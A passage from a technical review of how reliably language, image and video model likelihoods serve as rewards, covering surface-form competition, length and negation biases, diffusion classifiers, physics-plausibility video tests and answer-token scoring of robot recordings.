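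Rare words reduced accuracy more where the contrast depended on knowing a particular word. To prefer "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" to the same sentence with "lolled", a model must have learned that people can lug something but can't loll it. Accuracy on contrasts in word endings, such as singular and plural, was steady or slightly better with rare words. A likelihood reward may therefore be less reliable when a specification depends on an unusual verb or object.

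*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences as often implausible and too similar in structure. The pairs also usually appear with no text before them. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) reports that adding grammatical sentences before a pair raised pairwise accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences lowered it sharply, especially when they broke the same kind of rule as the pair, and unrelated text had almost no effect. The models tested are old, but the finding matters for any reward where the policy writes the text before the scored words, because the policy can then influence the score through that text.

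### Correct answers that compete with each other

Raw likelihood is much less reliable on tests of meaning than on grammatical pairs. Grammatical pairs differ by a word or an ending, while tests of meaning usually offer answers in quite different words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, so little is left for "Whirlpool bath".

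Because probabilities must sum to 1, different wordings of the same answer take probability from one another. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the option is written "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability.

Their correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the log-likelihood ratio under another name:

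PMI = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer)

*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy example. The question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the model's vocabulary has only three words. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word | Probability given the question | Probability without it | PMI |
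|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.41 |
| puppy | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.41 |
| cat | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.41 |

The model gives "dog" and "puppy", the two answers that name a barking animal, a combined probability of 0.6, but they split it, so "cat" has the highest raw likelihood. PMI ranks "dog" and "puppy" equally, ahead of "cat", because the question made both more probable and "cat" less so. Splitting the probability between synonyms therefore no longer puts them behind "cat".

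Applying this to a real model requires an estimate of p(answer). Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates with no context varied wildly, so they measured the answer's probability after a short phrase typical of the task. For "The bar closed because it was 3 AM", they subtracted the log-probability of "it was 3 AM" after the word "because".

They also used the bar example to show the effect of keeping the scored words fixed. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although both explain the closing equally well. A policy rewarded for the likelihood of its explanation would therefore gain about 4 points just by rounding the time. Rewards based on a known correct answer have the same sensitivity to synonyms. When they reversed the sentence and scored "the bar closed" after each explanation, both versions scored about −12. The instruction likelihood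 works in this second way, since it scores the same instruction after every behaviour.

The correction doesn't help on every test. The table shows the percentage of questions the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly on five of Holtzman and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Raw likelihood | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
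| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI removes whatever an answer's own probability contributes, even when it helps to identify the correct answer. On HellaSwag, an older language model wrote the wrong endings, and many are strange sentences even without the context, so their low probability is useful evidence against them. On ARC Easy, the correct answers are often stock phrases, so a bias towards common wording happens to favour them.

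### Length

Every extra token lowers a log-likelihood, so a plain sum tends to favour short texts. In one pair of options from *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), "moves" is one token and "stays still" is three, which favours "moves" whatever the question. The usual remedies are to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens or characters, or to use PMI. The choice of scoring rule matters, because the three rules compared in the paper agreed on the chosen option only about 58% to 63% of the time.

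The choice can reverse a comparison between models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six small Norwegian models, each pretrained on a different text collection, under two reasonable scoring setups. The two rankings were largely opposite, and the collection that ranked first under one setup was last under the other. Besides length correction, the setups differed in whether the model saw the list of options and in how the scores were averaged, so length correction is only part of the cause.

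In one test, the bias favoured long answers. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures. On one version of a bird-naming test, accuracy was 93.4% when the correct option was the longer one and 26.6% when it was the shorter. PMI lowered the first figure to 74.5% and raised the second to 46.5%, which moved errors from one group of questions to the other and raised the average by only half a point.

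Researchers currently pick a scoring rule for each test. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw log-likelihood for BLiMP, divides it by the number of characters for HellaSwag and ARC Easy, and uses PMI for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. This suits a benchmark with an answer key, where earlier work has shown which rule performs best. Someone who wants to reward a newly described behaviour has no answer key and would have to label some examples to find out which rule to use.

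### Instructions containing "not"

Specifications often include something to avoid. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word but reverses which answers are correct, so the two versions make a demanding matched pair.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions in a plain and a negated version, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the plain version correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the model. Among the commercial models, the rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the open models, repetition was more common when the original answer had a higher log-probability.

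These figures come from the answers that models wrote, which depend on which answer is most probable. Adding "not" can shift the probabilities without changing which answer that is. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports low accuracy on negated prompts, but also finds that the negation shifts the odds between the two candidate answers in a consistent direction. This favours the log-likelihood ratio over the raw likelihood. Suppose the forbidden answer has a probability of 0.95 without the instruction and 0.76 with it. It is still the most probable answer, so a raw likelihood rewards it most. All other answers together rise from 0.05 to 0.24. The log-likelihood ratio is −0.22 for the forbidden answer and +1.57 for the others together, so it correctly ranks the forbidden answer lower.

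A likelihood reward would fail if naming the forbidden thing made it more probable, which does happen. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gave the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and measured that word's probability with and without an instruction not to use it. Despite the instruction, the model used the word in 5% of samples when its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or more.

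Rana then separated the prompts where the model's top answer contained the forbidden word (failures) from those where it didn't (successes). The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. The effect was largest for words that had been improbable. Of 1,004 prompts where the original probability was below 0.2, only 62 failed, but in those the instruction raised the probability by 0.41 on average. A word that goes from 0.10 to 0.51 has a log-likelihood ratio of +1.63, so a reward based on the ratio would encourage what the instruction prohibits. Part of the difference between failures and successes follows from how the groups were defined, since a word can hardly be the top answer without a high probability. That definition doesn't require the instruction to have raised the probability, but the result comes from one model of modest size.

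### A likelihood ratio trained on preferences

The tests so far use models as they are. Developers can also train a likelihood to act as a reward, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare this with a more conventional reward model built on the same network. The implicit reward of a response is

b × [log p(response | prompt) − log p₀(response | prompt)]

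where p is the model being trained, p₀ is normally the same model before training, and b is a fixed positive number. The training data consist of pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and training widens the gap between their rewards. The conventional version, called an explicit reward model, uses the same pairs and the same training objective. It discards the token probabilities and instead computes the reward from the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers that summarises the text internally. A small added layer, the reward head, turns that list into one score.

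Razin and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which each prompt gave a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. They wrote four agreeing responses, which they marked as preferred, and four disagreeing ones. The reward head and the implicit reward both learned to rank these perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, the reward head was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had made the implicit reward rank the disagreeing paraphrases higher.

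They repeated the comparison with six chat models and two larger sets of preferences. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
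| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward does worst relative to the reward head when the subject stays the same and the wording changes. But when a reward trained on chat is used to score maths and code, the implicit reward is 10 points ahead of the reward head.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to what a single training step changes. With a reward head, raising the reward of one response also raises it for responses with similar hidden representations, which paraphrases tend to have. With an implicit reward, the step raises the probability of the particular tokens in the preferred response. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so others must fall, most likely those that would have fitted in the same place, especially synonyms. Training thus builds surface-form competition into the reward,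 so a paraphrase of a preferred response can lose reward while a paraphrase of a rejected one gains it.

They also tested whether an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model has to be able to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit reward and a reward head to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, although the model couldn't produce any valid routes. Dropping p₀ from the formula didn't close the gap with the reward head.

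Only part of this applies to a pretrained model without preference training. Before that training, p and p₀ are the same, so the implicit reward is zero for every response and there is nothing to test. The log-likelihood ratio used as a likelihood reward instead compares one network's probabilities with and without an instruction. The 2% accuracy on paraphrases came from training that lowered the probability of synonyms. A frozen pretrained model has not had that training, so we shouldn't expect its likelihoods to rank paraphrases backwards. But it still assigns likelihoods to exact strings of tokens, as the whirlpool bath and the 3:30 closing time show, and the endogenous reward has the same weakness.

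Wang and colleagues provide a closer comparison for untrained likelihoods. They fitted a simple classifier to the hidden representations of pretrained models, using ordinary English sentences and copies that a program had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than likelihood did, even in other languages. On Swedish, with Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC was 0.83, against 0.66 for likelihood. Likelihood did better at separating plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical. The hidden representations evidently contain distinctions that likelihood captures less clearly, but a classifier has to be trained to detect a particular distinction, and a likelihood reward is meant to avoid that training.

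An answer-token reward uses only the probability of a fixed token such as "Yes", not the probabilities of the response's own words. Razin and colleagues trained a version of this on the same preferences, and it ranked the paraphrases perfectly, as the reward head did. Without training, an answer-token reward can do much worse. When White and Arase asked the pretrained Gemma-4-E4B whether each sentence was acceptable, the probability of "Yes" picked the right sentence in 56.4% of the common-word pairs, while the same model's plain sentence likelihood picked it in 78.3%.

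## Matched-pair tests on images and video

A reward is used to compare different behaviours under the same instruction, whereas most tests of image generators compare different captions for the same picture. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and fail the other.

### The diffusion classifier

Li and colleagues used a text-to-image generator to choose between captions for a picture, with no further training. Their method, the diffusion classifier, uses the noise-prediction error in place of a likelihood:

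1. Add random noise to the picture, at a level between 1, which barely changes it, and 1,000, which all but erases it.
2. Run the network once with each caption, and record the squared error of each noise prediction.
3. Repeat with new noise and new levels, and choose the caption with the smallest average error.

Captions are easiest to tell apart at medium noise levels. In a test on 37 pet breeds, a single measurement per caption was most accurate around noise level 500. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why by having a generator restore a picture from different noise levels. With little noise, the generator restored the same picture whatever the caption, and with a lot, it followed the caption and replaced the original. At medium levels, the caption changed the details while the original still constrained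 the result.

The method is slow. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds on a single graphics card to classify one pet photograph, which took about 2,000 runs of the network. A reward based on the log-likelihood ratio needs only two captions, the instruction and an empty one. With 250 noise samples for each, scoring a single frame would still take about four seconds at that speed.

Li and colleagues tested the diffusion classifier on Winoground, a set of 400 examples with two pictures and two captions each. Both captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". A model gets an example right only if it picks the right caption for both pictures, so guessing gives 25%. Using Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open image generator, the diffusion classifier scored 38.5%, compared with 28.2% and 33.0% for two CLIP models and 89.5% for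 people.

That 2023 lead shrank to about two percentage points when Jeong and colleagues repeated the test with a slightly different set-up. Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 36% and the best CLIP model 34%. In the original result, most of the advantage came from captions that swap nouns. The diffusion classifier scored only 29.2% on captions that swap verbs, adjectives or prepositions, such as "a person sits and a dog stands".

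### Keeping the caption fixed

Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?*, had Stable Diffusion choose between pictures for a single caption, which is the comparison a reward needs to make. They scored each picture first by the raw prediction error, then by the error with the caption minus the error without it. The second score estimates the log-likelihood ratio with its sign reversed. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with a large CLIP model for comparison.

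| What the model must choose | Guessing | Raw error | Error minus no-caption error | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten similar photographs | 10 | 11.1 | 61.5 | 79.9 |
| One of two pictures with different verbs | 50 | 50.6 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| One of two pictures with different subjects | 50 | 55.0 | 80.5 | 90.7 |
| One of two pictures with different objects | 50 | 48.7 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| The right Winoground picture for both captions | 25 | 0.25 | 10.2 | 11.25 |

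Raw denoising error is useless for choosing which picture fits a caption because it depends almost entirely on the picture. Some pictures are easier to denoise than others, whatever the caption. On Winoground, the same picture had the lower raw error for both captions in nearly every example, so one choice was right and the other wrong. Both choices were right in only one of 400 examples.

Subtracting the no-caption error removes most of the raw error's bias towards one picture of a pair. The correction works less well for verbs than for objects, and instructions to a policy usually depend on a verb. In one verb pair, a person stands at a window in one picture and sits in the other. On Winoground, the corrected score still performs well below chance, as does CLIP's. Both presumably still favour one picture regardless of word order, though less often than the raw error does.

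Stable Diffusion XL is a newer and more capable generator, but it did worse than version 2.1 on everything except three subtests about captions, and worse than version 1.5 on most. It also gave two pictures exactly the same score far more often. Krojer and colleagues ruled out a bug in their code but could not explain the result. Jeong and colleagues note that computing the errors at low numerical precision can cause ties, which give a policy nothing to learn from.

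### Objects, numbers and positions

Jeong and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 33 tasks from ten datasets. They compared three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.0 and 3-medium) with five CLIP models. In every task, the model has to choose the right caption for a given picture, which is easier for a diffusion model than providing a reward would be.

One of the datasets, VisMin, is close to a strict matched-pair test. Two pictures differ in one small respect, and the model must match both to their captions, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage correct.

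| What differs | Five CLIP models | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 80–91 | 79 | 80 | 46 |
| Attribute, such as colour | 72–85 | 73 | 70 | 57 |
| Number of objects | 31–65 | 36 | 39 | 26 |
| Spatial relation | 8–9 | 19 | 13 | 44 |

The diffusion models trail the best CLIP models most on counting. On one counting dataset, Stable Diffusion 3-medium did no better than guessing, while the two best CLIP models reached 65%. The gap between the two groups is similar on the other counting datasets. On spatial relations, however, Stable Diffusion 3-medium is far ahead of every other model. If these results carry over to rewards, its likelihood would be a reasonable guide to whether a block is left of a bowl, but a very poor one to whether the bowl holds three blocks or four.

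Stable Diffusion 3-medium averaged 39% across the tasks, compared with 43% for the earlier versions, even though it generates complicated scenes much better than they do. Jeong and colleagues suspected that it scored lower because the test pictures were too unlike the ones it generates.

### Pictures from elsewhere

To check, they had each of the three models generate pictures from the same prompts, such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear". Three people then reviewed the pictures, and a picture was rejected if any of them judged it wrong or ambiguous. Each model had to match the remaining pictures to their original prompts rather than to alternatives with "right of", "above" or "below", for example.

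The models did far better on their own pictures. Stable Diffusion 3-medium picked the right number of objects for 91% of its own approved pictures but only 57% of version 2.0's. Version 2.0 scored 95% on its own and 61% on 3-medium's. Neither set was simply harder, since each model did well on the pictures where the other did badly. The best CLIP models scored at least 93% on both sets.

These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because a model could match a picture to the prompt that produced it even if the picture doesn't show what the prompt describes. Jeong and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that accuracy was higher on approved pictures than on the full set. But their figures suggest that a model's likelihood can favour the original prompt even when the model drew the picture wrongly. On position prompts, Stable Diffusion 3-medium chose the original prompt for 72%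 of all 400 of its pictures and 89% of the 113 approved ones. That implies about 65% for the 287 rejected pictures, where guessing would give 25%. Some rejected pictures were only ambiguous, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Stable Diffusion 2.0 chose the original prompt for only 33% of the same 400 pictures.

Frames from a robot simulator come from neither a camera nor the generator, so a likelihood reward computed on them will probably have the same gap. The closest match in these tests is CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes with plain coloured shapes. On CLEVR's colour-recognition task, Stable Diffusion 3-medium scored 63% and Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 85%, while the three largest CLIP models scored 95% to 99%. A reward for pushing the red block could fail simply because the model handles rendered blocks badly.

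Part of the problem is that the standard method gives every noise level the same weight. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3-medium was wrong every time at more than half of the noise levels in some tasks. Jeong and colleagues therefore used 5% of each dataset's labelled examples to learn a weight for each level, and another 5% to check the weights. This raised the accuracy of 3-medium from 63% to 98% on a CLEVR task that involved matching colours to shapes. Accuracy rose from 30% to 42% on a dataset about positions, and by only 5 percentage points on a counting dataset. The older versions, which were less sensitive to the noise level, gained little.

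Across seven datasets, 3-medium tended to gain more from reweighting when the test pictures looked less like its training pictures. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the idea that reweighting compensates for unfamiliar pictures.

No single set of weights worked on every task. A fixed weighting from earlier work lowered the accuracy of 3-medium on eight of nine tasks. Using only the noisier half of the levels gave 59% on the CLEVR colour task, slightly worse than making no change. Jeong and colleagues also taught the model a special word for each dataset's style and added it to the captions, but this made almost no difference.

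The fix that worked needs a few dozen labelled frames. That may be little effort for a usable reward, but an engineer would have to label new frames for each new simulator, and perhaps for each kind of instruction. The alternative is to change the frames themselves, as Rocamonde and colleagues did for their hill-climbing car.

### Possible and impossible videos

Testing whether a model's likelihood responds to motion requires video. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) did this in *LikePhys* with pairs of simulated videos, one physically possible and one impossible. They built twelve scenarios with balls, blocks, a pendulum, cloth, liquids and shadows, and rendered each in ten variations with different shapes, textures or surroundings. Within a variation, the camera, lighting and materials stay the same. In the impossible versions of a falling ball, for example, the ball bounces higher than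 gravity permits, sinks through the floor or jumps to another height.

The scoring extends the diffusion classifier to video. Yuan and colleagues add the same noise to both videos at ten evenly spaced levels, and average the error of the model's noise predictions. The model makes a mistake if the possible video has an error at least as large as the impossible one. The *plausibility preference error* is the share of such mistakes:

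preference error = average over variations of (pairs where error(possible) ≥ error(impossible)) / (all pairs)

This is 100% minus the pairwise accuracy, with ties counting as mistakes, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows each model's average over the twelve scenarios and its results on its best and worst scenarios, in percent.

| Video model | Average error | Best scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
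| AnimateDiff | 60.8 | 44.0 (river) | 78.6 (waving cloth) |
| AnimateDiff SDXL | 56.0 | 32.0 (moving shadow) | 82.9 (waving cloth) |
| ZeroScope | 53.3 | 38.6 (draped cloth) | 84.3 (waving cloth) |
| ModelScope | 52.9 | 33.3 (orbiting shadow) | 84.3 (waving cloth) |
| Mochi | 51.9 | 28.6 (draped cloth) | 84.4 (cube hitting spheres) |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8 | 23.3 (orbiting shadow) | 83.3 (cube hitting spheres) |
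| CogVideoX-2B | 48.2 | 18.3 (orbiting shadow) | 83.3 (cube hitting spheres) |
| Wan2.1 1.3B | 48.0 | 20.0 (pendulum) | 78.0 (river) |
| LTX 0.9.5 | 44.7 | 18.9 (cube hitting spheres) | 75.0 (orbiting shadow) |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 43.8 | 21.7 (droplet) | 68.0 (river) |
| Wan2.1 14B | 43.8 | 13.3 (pendulum) | 64.0 (river) |
| Hunyuan | 43.6 | 21.7 (pendulum) | 77.1 (waving cloth) |

Many results on individual scenarios are too far from 50% to come from guessing, even though the averages are close to it. The percentages imply 50 to 90 pairs per scenario. If the pairs were independent, guessing would usually give an error between about 37% and 63%. Wan2.1 14B had an error of only 13.3% on the pendulum, so it clearly picks up something about how pendulums swing. Mochi's 84.4% error on a cube crashing into a pile of spheres is almost as far from 50%, but in the wrong direction.

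Errors like Mochi's are worse for a reward than random noise. When a score ranks pairs at random, its mistakes tend to cancel over many attempts and give the policy no guidance. A score that is wrong 84% of the time pushes the policy towards the wrong behaviour, and more attempts only make the wrong ranking clearer. Measuring each likelihood more precisely doesn't help. Reversing the sign of the reward would make it right 84% of the time. But CogVideoX-5B was wrong on 83.3% of the pairs with the cube and only 23.3% of those with the orbiting shadow, so finding out where to reverse the sign takes labelled examples.

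Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events may be easier to model than real ones. This would fit the results for the waving cloth, where eight of the twelve models were wrong on more than three quarters of the pairs. In some of the impossible versions, parts of the cloth suddenly freeze, and a frozen cloth is easier to predict than a rippling one, even when the two videos are matched in appearance. Escontrela and colleagues' stationary robot arm seems to have got high likelihoods for the same reason.

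### What lowers the error

Newer and larger models generally did better. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered Wan2.1's error from 48.0% to 43.8%, though CogVideoX's larger version was slightly worse than its smaller one. Giving a model more frames also usually helped. Guidance strength, which controls how closely generated videos follow the prompt, made little difference.

Ranking models by preference error agrees moderately with human judgement. Yuan and colleagues had each model generate 120 videos of the same kinds of events, and people rated how well each video obeyed physics. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between those ratings and the preference error was 0.44, so the two put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. The best of three automatic judges reached 0.39. This is evidence that preference error can help identify which models make more plausible videos.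 But a reward has to score individual videos, and this result doesn't show that a video's likelihood tracks how plausible people find it.

The ranking also changes with the test set. On IntPhys, an older set of possible and impossible events such as objects vanishing behind a screen, Hunyuan again had the lowest error, at 30.5%. But Wan2.1 14B fell from joint second to nearly last, at 50.8%, and the original AnimateDiff, the worst model in the main test, came third, at 43.9%. A video model chosen for its results on one set of events could easily do poorly on another.

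Yuan and colleagues reworded the prompt in four scenarios and found no significant effect. They take this as a sign that the test is robust, which is fair, since all the wordings described the same event. But the result is not evidence that the likelihood follows an instruction. Both videos in a pair had the same prompt, such as "a pendulum swinging", so a model could rank every pair correctly while ignoring the prompt.

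A robot's reward also rarely needs to detect physically implausible motion, because a real robot can't break the laws of physics and a good simulator mostly prevents it. The reward more often has to distinguish between equally plausible behaviours, such as opening the upper drawer and opening the middle one. LikePhys doesn't test this, though it shows that a video likelihood can respond to fine differences in motion, and how often it responds in the wrong direction.

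### Real videos played backwards

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using real footage. It compared the noise-prediction error for each of 1,232 short clips with the error for the same clip in reverse. The clips showed everyday scenes, people, animals and physics demonstrations. The two versions of each clip differ only in the order of their frames.

Several of the 13 models gave the forward version the higher likelihood more often than chance, while others fell below 50%, as some models did in LikePhys. People did better than the models overall and on every group of clips except human actions. Wan2.2 A14B, a successor to the Wan2.1 models, came first in the combined ranking, and larger models tended to rank higher. The combined ranking correlated at 0.51 with the LikePhys ranking and at 0.67 with people's judgements of how well generated videos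 respected cause and effect.

A model might detect reversed motion without being sensitive to cause and effect. To test this, Xie and colleagues compared clips showing clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with clips without it, such as a car cruising along a road. If a likelihood reflects causes, reversal should be easier to detect in the first group. Hunyuan and both LTX models, which were among the best at telling forward from backward, showed little sign of this. Such a model might detect that a recording of a robot runs backwards but not whether the gripper moved the object or the object moved by itself.

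Neither test covers the strongest commercial video generators, because computing the error requires access to a model's weights. The generators' developers could run the tests internally, but outside researchers can't tell whether the improvement with size continues in those models.

Reversing a clip comes close to testing an instruction, since a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played backwards. Xie and colleagues gave both versions the forward clip's caption, so for some actions the reversed clip shows the opposite of its caption. But they found that the models' results remained significant with an empty caption, so the preference for forward clips doesn't depend on the words. Measuring the effect of the words would require subtracting the error without the caption, as Krojer and colleagues did for pictures, and checking whether changing "open the drawer" to "close the drawer"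 reverses the model's ranking of the same two clips.

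## Scoring recorded robot attempts with answer-token probabilities

The main example of an answer-token reward is TOPReward, in which Chen and colleagues score recordings of robots with open vision-language models that have had no training as reward models. The reward is the log-probability of "True" as the answer to whether the video shows the robot completing the instruction. At time t, it covers only the video so far:

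r(t) = log p("True" | video up to time t, prompt with the instruction)

The method scores the first frame alone, then longer and longer opening stretches, up to the whole recording, which gives a curve of the probability of "True". Each stretch takes one run of the network. If the model can recognise completion, "True" should be improbable while the arm is still reaching for the object and become more probable as the task gets done.

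For plots and most of their measurements, Chen and colleagues rescale each curve so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. The rescaled score has two problems that the raw log-probability doesn't. It can't be used during an attempt, because it requires the whole recording, and it gives a failed attempt the same maximum as a successful one.

### Reading a probability or asking for a number

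An alternative to using answer-token probabilities is to have the model write down how much of the task is complete. An earlier method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), does this by showing a model the frames of a recording in shuffled order and having it write a percentage for each.

Chen and colleagues compare the two methods by value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between frame order and score. VOC ranges from −1, when the score falls at every step, to 1, when it rises at every step. The recordings all show successful attempts. ManiRewardBench, which Chen and colleagues made, supplied 497 of them, covering 113 tasks and four kinds of robot, and Open X-Embodiment supplied 20 from each of 33 academic datasets. The table includes Robometer, the trained reward model mentioned earlier.

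| Method | Model | VOC on ManiRewardBench | VOC on Open X-Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Molmo2-8B | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.218 |
| TOPReward | Molmo2-8B | 0.619 | 0.525 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| Robometer | Robometer-4B | 0.858 | 0.838 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that open models understand the videos better than they can express in numbers. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B fit this, since the same network gives a much better ordering when the score is a token probability instead of a number it writes. But TOPReward and GVL also give the model different inputs. TOPReward keeps the frames in order and uses a longer stretch of video for each later score, so the model gets a clue about elapsed time that GVL removes by shuffling the frames.

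### Why scoring the instruction's words did worse

For a fixed instruction, the instruction likelihood should in theory rank recordings in the same order as the log-likelihood ratio. But Chen and colleagues found the instruction likelihood less effective than the probability of "True".

They suspect that objects in view inflate it. Written out for the earlier example, "peel the apple", the reward is

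log p(peel | video) + log p(the | video, peel) + log p(apple | video, peel the)

An apple on the table already raises the last term in the first frame, before the robot has moved, and the term stays high if the robot pushes the apple aside or drops it. Only the first term depends directly on peeling, and an instruction that names more objects would further reduce that term's share of the score.

The prompt may add another difficulty, because it presents the task as already complete and the model has to predict only which task it was. A knife held against an apple could make "peel" very probable long before the apple is peeled. The score would then measure how obvious the robot's aim is rather than whether the robot has achieved it.

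The answer-token version puts the instruction in the prompt, so the probabilities of the instruction's words don't count toward the score. The apple could still make the model more likely to answer "True", though, and VOC wouldn't show this.

### A clock would score perfectly

A counter that went up by one at every frame would have a VOC of 1 on every recording, regardless of the instruction or what the robot did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating VOC as a test of whether a reward depends on the instruction. VOC also uses only successful recordings, in which time and progress advance together.

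*RoboValue* (2026) proposes a check called Cycle-VOC, which plays the recorded states forwards and then backwards while the playback time keeps increasing. A score that tracks the state of the task should rise and then fall, whereas a score that only tracks elapsed time keeps rising and is penalised in the second half.

### Changing the instruction

Chen and colleagues tested how the instruction affects the score by taking videos of 20 tasks and scoring each video against all 20 instructions. This gave a 20-by-20 matrix with the correct pairings on the diagonal. They converted the scores to positive weights and rescaled the matrix until every row and column summed to 1. If the instruction had no effect, the diagonal would average 0.05. The diagonal averaged 0.420 for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.376 with Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 0.149 for Robometer.

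The rescaling removes any tendency for a video or an instruction to score high regardless of what it is paired with. That makes the matrix a fair test of matching videos to instructions, but a policy in training would receive the unrescaled scores, which still include those tendencies.

A simpler comparison uses the raw reward, which averaged −1.68 across 150 successful recordings with the correct instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 19% and 0.6% for "True". This is good evidence that the instruction affects the reward.

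Testing a score with instructions borrowed from other tasks gives much weaker evidence about near misses. The tasks in ManiRewardBench include folding a towel, pouring tea and rotating a banana, so a borrowed instruction will often name objects that aren't in the video. A score that only checked for the named objects could do well. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's scores for drawer videos collapsed when the instruction was "pick up the cup", but Robometer could not tell the requested drawer from the other one.

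### The same video with the other object named

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested near misses more closely in *ARS*. They simulated a robot arm moving one of two objects on a table, and paired each of 500 videos with the correct instruction and with one that named the other object. According to the simulator's records, the gripper never approached the other object, so the correct progress for the second instruction is zero throughout.

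With the correct instructions, TOPReward had a VOC of 0.930 using Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.945 using the 32B model. With the wrong instructions, its score still rose for 63% of the running time using the 8B model and 62% using the 32B model. A score that varied at random would rise about half the time, so TOPReward was still giving credit for moving the wrong object.

The level of the score was more informative than whether it rose or fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average final score with the correct instruction exceeded the average peak with the wrong one by 0.685 for the 8B model and 0.756 for the 32B model, compared with 0.366 for Robometer. TOPReward therefore responds to which object the instruction names, and a reward based on the final level could use this difference. Rewarding step-by-step increases instead would mostly encourage the robot to carry on with the wrong object.

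Hu, Lu and colleagues also had a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, write percentages in the GVL style. Its VOC was only 0.637, but its score rose 10% of the time when the instruction was wrong. Choosing between the two methods by VOC would favour the one that gave more credit for the wrong object, though the comparison is imperfect because the methods used different models.

*ProgressCompass* (2026) tests another kind of near miss, the unfinished task, by cutting videos short while keeping the full instruction, so that every action shown is correct but some are missing. TOPReward's progress estimates were off by an average of 50.3 points out of 100, against 7.3 for a model trained to estimate progress. TOPReward was off by 32.5 points when the instructions came from unrelated domains, where the correct value is zero throughout. The whole test has only 15 items. If it used rescaling, part of the error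 on shortened videos may come from that, because rescaling sets the highest point of every clip to 100.

### Separating successes from failures

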